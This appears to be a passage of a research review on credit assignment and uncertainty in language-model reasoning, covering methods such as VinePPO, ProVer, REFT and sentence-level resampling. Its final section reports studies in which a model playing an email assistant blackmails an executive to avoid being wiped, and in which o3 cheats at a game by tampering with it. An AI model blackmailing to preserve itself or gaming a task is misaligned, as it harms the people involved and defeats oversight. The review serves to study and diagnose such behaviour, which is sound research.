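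Training can tolerate much noisier estimates than diagnosis can. VinePPO's estimates are unbiased for any number of continuations K, so their errors tend to cancel over thousands of steps. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH, VinePPO scored 19.9% with one continuation per step, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine, compared with 18.1% for PPO.

*ForkGRPO* (2026), which trains *diffusion* language models (models that fill in a text over several passes instead of from left to right), measured how often a small sample of continuations gives a difference the same sign as an estimate from 32 continuations. The signs agreed 74.4% of the time with two continuations, 84.1% with four, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with 16. These figures overstate the accuracy of small samples, because the small samples came from the same 32 continuations. The reported error also fell from 0.22 with four continuations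 to 0.07 with eight, although doubling the sample should reduce it by only about a third.

Many continuations are also wasted because most steps have an advantage close to zero, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found. *FOCUS* (2026) therefore runs each new continuation from the point where it should most reduce the error of the estimates, instead of dividing continuations evenly among the points. Other methods choose where to test before running any continuations.

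### Boundaries set by improbable tokens

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses token probability to choose these points. It calls each token with a probability below a threshold a *cutpoint* and ends a segment after every five cutpoints, however many other tokens lie between them. A run of near-certain tokens can hardly change the chance of success, so separate estimates within it would measure nearly the same value. The method also applies a segment's advantage only to its cutpoints and leaves the other tokens out of the update.

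With nine continuations at each boundary, RhoMath 1.1B solved 56.7% of GSM8K problems. Boundaries at line breaks or at fixed lengths gave lower accuracy, even though both used more continuations. Segments with two cutpoints did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse.

But most of the gain over GRPO didn't require any continuations. GRPO alone scored 45.7%. When Guo and colleagues excluded confident tokens from its updates, it scored 53.6%, which is 72% of the full method's gain and about level with VinePPO. They suggest that the exclusion reduces overfitting, since GRPO's accuracy on the training problems kept rising after its accuracy on new ones had levelled off. The benefit may not carry over to other settings, because excluding high-probability tokens hurt GRPO on the logic puzzles in the previous section.

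For longer responses, Guo and colleagues sample a tree. The model writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways. The average result below a branching point estimates the probability of success from that point, and the branches are also used as training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way solved 73.6% of MATH-500 problems within about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% after GRPO. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so the training mostly taught the model to reach its answers sooner.

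### A judge proposes, continuations test

Running continuations takes more work for an agent that acts over many turns, because software must also restore the state of the agent's environment. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents ProVer, a method that tests at most one segment per group of attempts.

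1. The agent attempts a task eight times. ProVer goes ahead only if one, two or three attempts succeed.
2. A separate language model, the judge, reads the shortest successful attempt and previews of the failed ones, which it can also search. It identifies a difficulty that recurs in the failures and proposes up to four consecutive turns in which the successful attempt overcame or avoided it.
3. The software restores the state before those turns, and the agent continues eight times. It does the same from the state after them.
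4. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in it. All other advantages stay the same.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If two of eight continuations succeed from before the segment and five of eight succeed from after it, the success rate rises by 0.375, and the segment's tokens get 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125.

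Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) and answering questions with a search tool (SearchQA). One control used GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer had continuations. Another method, CriticSearch, assigns credit directly from a language model's evaluation of each action.

| Model | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
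|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| 2B | GRPO, extra attempts | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| 2B | CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 54.3 |
| 2B | ProVer | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| 4B | GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| 4B | GRPO, extra attempts | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| 4B | CriticSearch | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 |
| 4B | ProVer | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

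ProVer's average was 5.4 percentage points (9.91%) higher than GRPO's for the smaller model and 4.3 points (7.12%) higher for the larger. Extra attempts alone brought no gain on average, so it mattered how the agent used them.

The size of the gain is less certain. Jung and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times but don't report repeated training runs. On ALFWorld, the control for the larger model needed only about 12 extra attempts per update to match ProVer's sampling. Each tested segment takes 16 continuations, so ProVer must have tested only about 74 segments across all 100 updates. The 4.5-point gain on ALFWorld amounts to six of the 134 test games.

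To find out whether the judge's choice mattered, they replaced it with random segments and also tried other judges, all with the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Segment chosen by | Average over the three tasks | Positive estimates on SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 59.7 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.8 | 71.2% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 61.5 | 72.4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 62.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 62.4 | 58.5% |

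Testing random segments was no better than plain GRPO, but the judges found better segments to test. With eight continuations on each side, a segment that has no effect still gets a positive estimate up to 40% of the time, and the segments chosen by each of the four judges got positive estimates more often than that. The headline gain over GRPO, 4.3 points, comes from gpt-5.4-mini, the judge with the highest average. With the other three judges, the gain was 1.4 to 2.7 points. The larger gpt-5.4 did worse than gpt-5.4-mini, which suggests that much of the difference between judges is noise from training.

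ProVer also gives up the unbiased estimates that let VinePPO work with few continuations. It discards negative estimates, so it keeps errors that favour a segment and drops those that count against it, a bias that Jung and colleagues acknowledge. When the success rate is near 50%, a segment with no effect receives an average bonus of about 0.10, which is small compared with the GRPO advantage of 0.63 to 0.88 in the successful attempts that ProVer uses.

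The larger model generated 2.4% more tokens per update than under GRPO on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on SearchQA. The judge cost 4 to 11 cents per update. Each update took 10% longer on ALFWorld but 62% longer on SearchQA, where the time rose from 1.39 to 2.25 minutes.

### Judge, entropy or attention

Jung and colleagues didn't test a version of ProVer that picks segments by entropy. They compared ProVer with an adaptation of Segment Policy Optimization, which averaged 60.6 with the larger model, but this adaptation splits each successful attempt into equal thirds instead of placing boundaries at improbable tokens. Their results suggest that using a judge works better than random choice or fixed boundaries, but don't show whether it works better than using entropy.

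A judge can use the outcome of each attempt, which entropy doesn't reflect, to pick out an action that the agent took with confidence in the successful attempt and omitted in the failures. It can also treat two differently worded actions as the same. But it needs both successes and failures to compare, so it can't find a mistake that every attempt contains.

*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to choose where to start new continuations. Its method, AttnRL, scores each step by how strongly steps at least four places later attend to it, then branches at the two earliest steps in the top 20%. On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7 with AttnRL, 66.3 with GRPO and 66.9 with TreeRL, an earlier method that branches at uncertain tokens. AttnRL also skips problems that look too easy and gives harder ones more continuations, so the choice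 of branching point may account for only part of its lead.

They also blocked attention to single steps, and accuracy fell more when the step was in the top 20%. This would probably happen even if these steps were not decision points, because blocking a heavily used step removes more information. The model may need a step later even if it was never likely to write a different one, as with the digits in the compression experiments.

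### Crediting a search by what it finds

Some tasks produce intermediate results that software can check without running continuations. For example, when an agent answers questions by searching, software can look for the known answer in the retrieved passages. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to credit searching and answering separately.

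Suppose an agent attempts a question five times. In three attempts it finds a passage with the answer, but in one of these it still answers wrongly. In the other two it finds nothing and guesses correctly from memory. GRPO gives each right answer +0.5 and the wrong one −2, so the three attempts that found the evidence total −1. In ordinary training of a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose on all seven tests, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the share of correct answers backed by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%.

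Grounded Credit Assignment adds a correction of at most 10% to each token's advantage. The correction is positive for searches up to the first one that retrieves the answer, even if the final answer is wrong. It is negative for redundant searches and for answers that misuse or ignore available evidence.

Within a step, the method uses token probabilities to divide the correction among the tokens. In useful searches, more goes to tokens that were improbable compared with the alternatives and to positions with high entropy, such as a crucial search term. In steps that receive a negative correction, more goes to tokens the model was confident in, such as a wrong year. An improbable token in a useful search therefore gets more credit when the answer is right and less blame when it is wrong, which neither damping nor upweighting does.

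Average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.3% to 52.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the share of correct answers backed by evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%.

Little of this depends on token probability. When Liu, Chen and colleagues spread the same correction evenly within each type of step, the smaller model kept 4.65 of its 5.70-point gain. Even the remaining 1.05 points are doubtful, because two mathematically identical ways of halving the correction gave average accuracies of 41.2% and 43.7% in their sensitivity tests. Token weighting made a bigger difference to searching. The agent retrieved the answer in 64.7% of attempts with it and 57.9% without it.

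The method requires known answers during training. It checks for them by matching text, so a passage that mentions the answer without supporting it also counts as evidence.

### Spreading rollouts over openings

Another way to learn more from the same number of rollouts is to start them differently. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how much the first token matters by forcing each of the model's 20 most probable first tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most probable token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth 0.000013. But 87.7% of responses were correct after the most probable token and 85.4% after the twentieth.

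Across nine pairs of model and dataset, accuracy after the top opening and after the twentieth differed by at most 6.3 percentage points. The comparison averages over problems, so an opening could still help on some and hurt on others. It also used instruction-tuned models. For the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70.0% after the top opening to 55.3% after the twentieth, while the instruction-tuned version scored 96.7% and 96.6%. That drop fits the earlier finding that openings can matter a great deal in base models.

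The openings lead to different solutions. Even with the first token removed, responses that began with the twentieth opening varied more in meaning than ordinary samples. Kim and No's method, REFT, picks four of the 20 openings at random for each problem and divides the rollouts evenly among them. The model samples all later tokens as usual, and generation takes about as long as with GRPO.

Over three training runs for each of three models, REFT raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 3.1 to 5.1 points compared with GRPO. Most of this gain came from tests with only 30 or 40 problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the gain was 0.8 to 1.4 points. REFT also raised the share of problems that models solved at least once in 64 attempts by about 3 points on average over the four tests, so the higher accuracy didn't come from narrowing the range of solutions.

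The benefit seems to come from what the models learn after the opening. When Kim and No excluded the first token from the updates, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% on GSM8K with GRPO and 85.8% with REFT. They also tried spreading the rollouts over alternatives at other positions, which gave 85.3% at the second token and 85.4% at the position with the highest entropy among the first 64. The full method scored 86.3% and GRPO 84.5%. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they don't suggest that the most uncertain position is the best place to explore.

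## Uncertainty that a confident final answer hides

By the time a reasoning model states its answer, the answer's token usually has a probability close to 1, even if another attempt at the same question would end differently. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a question lead to A and 40% lead to B, and the model assigns a probability of 99% to whichever answer the solution has reached. The final token's probability in a single run would not reveal this split, but running the model a hundred times would produce about 60 answers of A and 40 of B.

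The entropy of the answer splits into two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer given the reasoning) + I(answer; reasoning)

The last term is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning text reduces uncertainty about the answer. In this example, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits. Sampling the reasoning resolves 0.89 bits of it, which leaves 0.08 bits for the final token.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect *implicit answer conditioning*. In one example the correct answer is 2 inches, but the reasoning converges on 3, and the model becomes more confident in 3 than it was without reasoning. They tested four models on four sets of questions about images and judged each confidence score by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Without reasoning, scores based on the answer's token probabilities were often the best. With reasoning,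 those scores ranked answers worse, even where accuracy improved. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority remained a reliable score.

Drawing several samples doesn't help if the score averages the wrong quantity. One score that Welch and colleagues tested averages −log P over the sampled answers. For ten solutions to the question above, it would be about 0.01 nats, which suggests almost no uncertainty, even if counting the answers showed that six solutions ended in A and four in B.

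### Certain and wrong, undecided and right

Agreement between samples measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer, which is different from the chance that the answer is right. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty over the possible answers before any reasoning and uncertainty about whether an answer is reliable given the reasoning that led to it.

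Zur and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a problem in which a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and asked for the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The model correctly worked out that the book cost 25, so the answer should have been a 3% profit. But it then wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted sharply to a 3% loss. The model became more certain of its answer as the answer became more likely to be wrong. GPT-3.5 did the same when it named Mia Sara instead of Robin Tunney.

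A model can also be undecided when its most common answer is right. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time, a majority vote over many samples will almost always be correct, although most single samples are wrong.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, measured how often a model's most common answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered each MATH-500 problem 16 times, and its most common answer was correct on 68.0% of the problems. On another 15.6%, the correct answer appeared at least once but was not the most common. On the remaining 16.4%, it never appeared, so no method of counting those 16 answers could have found it.

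### Predicting the alternatives from hidden states

As an alternative to resampling, Zur and colleagues tried to predict the outcome distribution from the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token before producing next-token probabilities. They first measured outcome distributions on ten AQuA word problems with Forking Paths Analysis. Then they trained a *linear probe*, which combines the numbers in a hidden state using fixed weights, to predict the distribution at each token. The loss below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measured and predicted distributions, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

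| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

Gemma is a control because it processed the text but did not generate it. Its fairly low loss means that the text alone contains much of the information about where the solution is heading. Llama's lower loss suggests that its own states contain additional information, but Gemma is also the smaller model, so its states may be less informative about any mathematical text.

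A more serious problem is that the held-out data were other tokens from the same ten texts. Bigelow and colleagues showed in *Forking Fast* that outcome distributions barely change between most neighbouring tokens, so a probe could score well just by identifying which part of which text a token came from. Zur and colleagues don't report the natural baseline of copying the distribution from the nearest training token. Their average loss also comes mostly from stretches where the distribution is flat, so it doesn't show whether a probe detects a fork. A test on new questions would be much more informative.

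Their other experiment changed the hidden states to see when the model could still reach a different answer:

1. They collected 500 texts that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that ended in other answers.
2. They subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of text with about 80% accuracy, and worked best near the end, where the answer had probably already appeared.
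3. They added this direction to the hidden states from a given token onward and sampled ten continuations.
4. They recorded how much more often the model reached the chosen answer than it did without the change.

In the book problem, steering the model toward "3% profit" worked fairly often until the model wrote "loss", and almost never afterwards. Across the tokens of that text, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the chosen answer's original probability, both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues picked questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten attempts.

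They conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is undecided. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Some correlation would also appear if steering success and the chosen answer's probability both tend to fall as a text proceeds. Using steering in place of resampling would still take a lot of work, since each direction required a thousand texts with known endings.

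Other researchers use hidden states to predict whether an answer will be correct. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that linear classifiers could often do this after only a few tokens of reasoning, though less well on harder questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions, using only texts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (guessing gives 0.5). Only 45 of the 412 attempts were incorrect, so the margin of error is roughly ±0.07. Across questions, surface features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, so much of the signal may just reflect question difficulty.

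Knowing that a question is hard doesn't locate the step where a solution goes wrong. Fan's probes identified key steps in advance with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.66, and token entropy reached 0.53 to 0.58. *ParaTempo* (2026) found token-level signals similarly weak at predicting whether the answer a text was heading toward would stay the same, scoring at most 0.58. Fan's probes did better on some models when they were also given the step itself, reaching 0.79 for Qwen3 and 0.70 for Llama. By then it is too late to guide the model's choice, but the probes could still help someone reviewing the text afterwards.

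### Branching at the least confident position

Ordinary repeated sampling starts every attempt from the question. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, start them from a later point, which they intend to be the model's least confident position:

1. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of a solution greedily.
2. At each position, the software averages the log-probabilities of the ten most probable tokens, then picks the position with the lowest average.
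3. The model writes 32 continuations from just before that position.
4. The most common final answer wins.

The table compares this with a majority vote over 32 complete solutions. Token counts are in millions and cover the whole test.

| Test | Model | Whole solutions, tokens | Fork-Think, tokens | Whole solutions, accuracy | Fork-Think, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 14.2 | 80.1% | 81.8% |
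| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-8B | 22.6 | 20.3 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Phi-4 14B | 12.2 | 11.2 | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 22.0 | 15.9 | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-8B | 25.2 | 21.4 | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 14B | 13.5 | 12.5 | 62.6% | 66.6% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 60.4 | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-8B | 72.4 | 54.2 | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| GPQA | Phi-4 14B | 54.9 | 53.1 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

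Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 0.4 points higher on average, but it was 4.8 points lower with DeepSeek-8B on GPQA.

However, the printed formula selects the lowest average, which marks a position where the model is nearly certain rather than least confident. The average is highest when the candidates are equally likely. It is −2.3 for ten equal candidates and −8.2 if one has 99.9% and nine share the rest.

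The results suggest the software follows the formula as printed. Al-Khalili and colleagues also tried branching at the highest average and at the highest entropy, which should both pick uncertain positions. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, these rules used 17.9 and 18.8 million tokens, similar to each other and well above the main method's 14.2 million. Averaged over both AIME tests and all three models, accuracy was 78.3% with the main method, 77.5% with entropy and 76.0% with the highest average. The researchers didn't test branching at a random position, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing the fork by confidence helps.

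Sharing the start of a solution also can't account for all the saved tokens. On AIME 2024, with 32 continuations for each of 30 problems, sharing a prefix of up to 2,048 tokens can save at most 1.9 million tokens. The saving with Qwen3-8B was 6 million, so the continuations must also have been shorter. The shared prefix was decoded greedily from a slightly different prompt, which could partly explain this.

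A simpler way to save tokens is to draw whole solutions one at a time and stop when the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. This method, adaptive self-consistency, used fewer tokens than Fork-Think in eight of the nine comparisons. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, it used 10.4 million tokens and scored 80.1%. Adding the same kind of stopping rule to Fork-Think cut its use to 7.0 million tokens and left its score at 81.8%, so the late start may save tokens beyond what early stopping saves.

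All 32 continuations inherit any mistake in the greedy opening, so they may agree on a wrong answer that separately sampled whole solutions would have outvoted.

Advice on where to branch also conflicts. Al-Khalili and colleagues found that later forks often gave higher accuracy, but different questions fork at different positions, so the late forks may have come from easier questions. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, recommend branching early. They restarted a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens, and accuracy fell substantially in both cases.

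That drop is puzzling because the success probability is a martingale, so new continuations of ordinary sampled prefixes should, on average, be correct as often as the original answers. Perhaps the restart changed the prompt format or the sampling settings. If the scores came from majority votes, the shared prefixes could also have lowered them by making the votes less independent.

### How training removes the signal

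Yang, Li and Holtzman also measured how much *alignment training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give responses people prefer, narrows the choice of continuations. Their *branching factor* is

B = exp(average entropy per token, in nats)

A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it chose each token from four equally likely options. Alignment training reduced the branching factor two to five times overall, and by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, at the start of a response.

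Which training stage lowered the branching factor more depended on the model. On a story-writing task, training on example responses lowered it by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and training on preferences lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, even in base models writing random strings. Replacing the model's own prefix with random tokens raised it again.

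These figures include variation in wording, so a lower branching factor doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers vary less. Yang and colleagues argue that a low branching factor predicts more stable majority votes. But two of their reasoning models had the same branching factor, 1.23, and the accuracy of single answers varied almost twice as much in the smaller one (standard deviations of 27.1 and 14.3 points). Because of the drop in branching factor, an entropy threshold chosen for a base model will probably flag far fewer tokens after alignment training.

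Rewarding correct answers can remove uncertainty about the answer itself, and Fan gives an example. Suppose the answer is A for 70% of problems and B for the other 30%, and a model can't tell which are which. If it answers A 70% of the time, it is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of attempts, compared with 70% if it always answers A. Training for correct answers therefore pushes it to always answer A. Before training, ten samples would typically split about seven to three, which is a useful warning. Afterwards all ten agree, including on the 30% of problems where they are wrong.

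An identity makes the incentive explicit. If q(a) is the share of samples that give answer a, and p is the share that give the correct answer, then

p = ½ [2p − Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The expression in brackets is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts. Its average over the whole group of problems is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%. The last term is half the chance that two samples agree, whether or not they are right. On a single problem, a wrong answer still earns no reward in total. The harm comes when training on problems with one answer changes what the model does on similar-looking problems that have a different answer.

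Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps and divided the model's errors on MATH-500 into four parts. The figures are percentages of single attempts at temperature 1.

| Source of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 instead of 0.6 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Further errors that a majority vote of 16 removes | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Correct answer appears in 16 attempts but loses the vote | 15.6 | 16.8 |
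| Correct answer never appears in 16 attempts | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | 61.2 | 48.6 |

After this training, single attempts were much more accurate, but majority-vote accuracy fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.8%. A rule that flags problems for review when too few samples agree would probably flag fewer of them after the training, even though the majority answer is still wrong on about a third of all problems.

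The evidence that GRPO strengthens wrong majorities is weaker than the evidence that it makes answers more uniform. The rise from 15.6% to 16.8% amounts to six problems out of 500 in one training run. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts fell from 89.4% to 86.8%, which is harder to attribute to chance. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct solutions. But it ranked whole texts, and a rare text may just be an unusual way to reach a common answer.

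Fan proposes training on the Brier score for most of the run, by subtracting from each sample's reward the share of the other samples that gave the same answer. So far this has worked only in small simulations. In one where the model could not tell the problems apart, training with GRPO pushed the probability of every correct minority answer below 1%, while training on the Brier score kept them all above 1%. Preserving these signs of uncertainty came with much lower single-attempt accuracy, 46.6% compared with 64.4% for GRPO.

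### What the path adds to repeated answers

Sampling ten whole answers and counting how often each final answer occurs should be the baseline for any measure of uncertainty. It needs no access to token probabilities or hidden states, and it measures uncertainty that the final token hides. For a 200-token answer, it takes 2,000 tokens, compared with 1.2 million for the earlier example of Forking Paths Analysis, which would still take more than 100,000 with smoothing.

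The evidence that examining paths improves accuracy is weak. Fan tested a search that built solutions step by step, sampling two candidates for each step and keeping the one whose continuations more often reached the known correct answer. Even with access to the correct answer, the search ranged from 9.6 points less accurate than a majority vote of 16 whole answers to 2.8 points more accurate, while using a roughly similar number of tokens.

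Path-level measurements help explain one particular text. Ten answers to the book problem can show that the model sometimes reaches a profit and sometimes a loss, but they can't show that the word "loss" set the direction of this solution. Someone who wants to correct the solution, or build a training pair from it, needs that location. Similarly, after an agent has acted, a reviewer may want to know which step made the action likely.

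The two methods work well in sequence. If whole answers disagree, a search like Pivotal Token Search can then look for the point in the text where the likely answer changed. Single greedy continuations are a poor shortcut. Fan found that tokens that turned a greedy continuation from wrong to right changed the success rate of ordinary samples at temperature 1 by only −1 to +4 percentage points.

If the answers all agree, large forks are probably rare in the model's ordinary output, because the variance identity leaves little outcome variance for them to explain. But ten answers are a small sample, and a model that gives a different answer a quarter of the time will still produce ten matching answers about 6% of the time. If training has taught the model to give the same wrong answer every time, resampling won't reveal the error. Finding it requires an outside check, such as a calculation,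 a source or a different model.

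## Which sentences lead a model to a harmful action

A reviewer who wants to know why an AI agent took a harmful action will usually look for a sentence in its reasoning rather than a token. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bogdan and Macar argue for working with sentences because a reasoning text has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and each sentence often makes a single claim. The mathematical solutions they studied averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. Running 100 continuations from every sentence therefore takes about 14,000 continuations per solution, compared with about 420,000 from every token.

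### Replacing a sentence with a different idea

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's influence on the final answer in four steps.

1. The model writes 100 continuations from just after the sentence.
2. It writes another 100 from just before the sentence, so each opens with a replacement.
3. An embedding model, which turns a sentence into numbers that reflect its meaning, compares each replacement with the original. The software keeps only the continuations whose replacement has a similarity below 0.8.
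4. The software compares the final answers in the two groups.

The result is the sentence's *counterfactual importance*, a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σₐ p′(a) log( p′(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a after the original sentence, and p′(a) is the share after a replacement with a different meaning. With two possible answers, a success rate of 80% after the original and 30% after the replacements gives an importance of 0.58 nats. Rates of 50% and 53% give about 0.002 nats.

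The filter removes many replacements that only reword the original, but it also changes what the method measures. A sentence's advantage, like a token's, is small if the model was unlikely to write anything different. If 90% of the replacements repeat the original idea and the success rate after the other 10% differs by 50 points, the advantage is only 5 points. Counterfactual importance ignores how likely the alternatives were, so it can be high for an idea the model was almost certain to express. With only 10% of the replacements left, it is estimated from about ten continuations, and the success rate after those replacements has a standard error of up to 16 points. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity in the data, so about half of all replacements count as different whatever they mean.

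Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions by the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had higher average importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Calculation was the most common category, at 33% of sentences, compared with 16% for planning and 14% for uncertainty. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

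One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on track to answer 20, which counts a leading zero, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal. The success rate then rose sharply, and the model reached the correct answer, 19. Sentence 13 contains no arithmetic, so someone checking the arithmetic would have no reason to examine it.

The result for uncertainty has more support than the result for calculation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran 50 continuations from each step of solutions by small Qwen3 models. They call a step *consequential* if it very probably changed the chance of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. In correct solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode, calculation and uncertainty steps were most often consequential. They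 also object to measuring importance by divergence, because divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model toward or away from an answer, and it grows when probability moves among irrelevant answers.

### What led to blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on harmful behaviour by AI agents. A model plays Alex, an assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model classified the outcomes, which ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

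Deleting a sentence often fails to remove its idea, because the model expresses it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure *resilience*, the number of rounds an idea survives:

1. The model rewrites the text from the target sentence onward.
2. The software looks for the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If its similarity to the target is above a threshold, the score rises by one, and the model rewrites the text from that sentence onward. The software then compares the new sentences with the original target again.
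4. The process stops when no sentence is similar enough, or at a maximum number of rounds.

They then revise the importance measure to use only continuations in which the idea never returns. They call this *counterfactual++ importance*.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their revised importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which at even odds corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. This difference appears only under the revised measure, since all the categories scored about the same under the original one.

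The revision is seriously biased because it selects continuations by what happens after the deletion. Suppose half of all continuations end in blackmail whether or not a certain planning sentence is present, and every continuation that ends in blackmail states the plan at some point. The filter keeps only continuations that never state the plan, and none of these end in blackmail, so the sentence wrongly appears to raise the blackmail rate from zero to 50%.

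The same bias would exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements if they were more common in texts that end in blackmail. Their low score is therefore more convincing than the high score for plans. The labelling also made a low score less likely, because a plan that emphasized survival counted as self-preservation. In a separate test, inserting self-preservation statements had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

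Even so, the score is suspiciously small. Two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same 50/50 split of outcomes differ by about 0.01 on average by chance. An average score of 0.001 to 0.003 suggests that the analysis pooled many continuations, or that the outcome hardly varied after most of these sentences. If the outcome hardly varied, no sentence at those positions could have had much effect.

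These results suggest that removing a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" would usually leave the decision unchanged. Such a sentence is therefore a poor place to look for the cause, although a reviewer would naturally stop at it. It could still be a good warning sign, because a sentence can predict an action without causing it. The results also don't rule out a role for self-preservation. The model has already read in the emails that it will be wiped, and a motive could affect the decision without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result suggestive for these reasons.

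### Resampling whole actions

Companies often don't let outsiders resample from the middle of a model's reasoning, but an outsider can restart an agent between actions. Gerson and Aditya did this with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which played a form of tic-tac-toe against a program. The models could give up points for a suggested move or cheat by tampering with the game.

In runs where o3 cheated, the most influential action was an early attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed with an error and gave o3 no useful information, but cheating became more likely afterwards. In one run where o3 instead went straight to a practice game, the share of continuations in which it paid for a move rather than cheating rose from about 50% to 80%. GPT-5 did not become more likely to cheat after inspecting the code.

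The evidence for o3 comes from four runs. With 20 continuations on each side of an action, a difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of 16 points, but the same pattern appeared in all four runs. The action itself looks like ordinary curiosity, so a reviewer who examined only the cheating would miss it.

### Influence without a turning point

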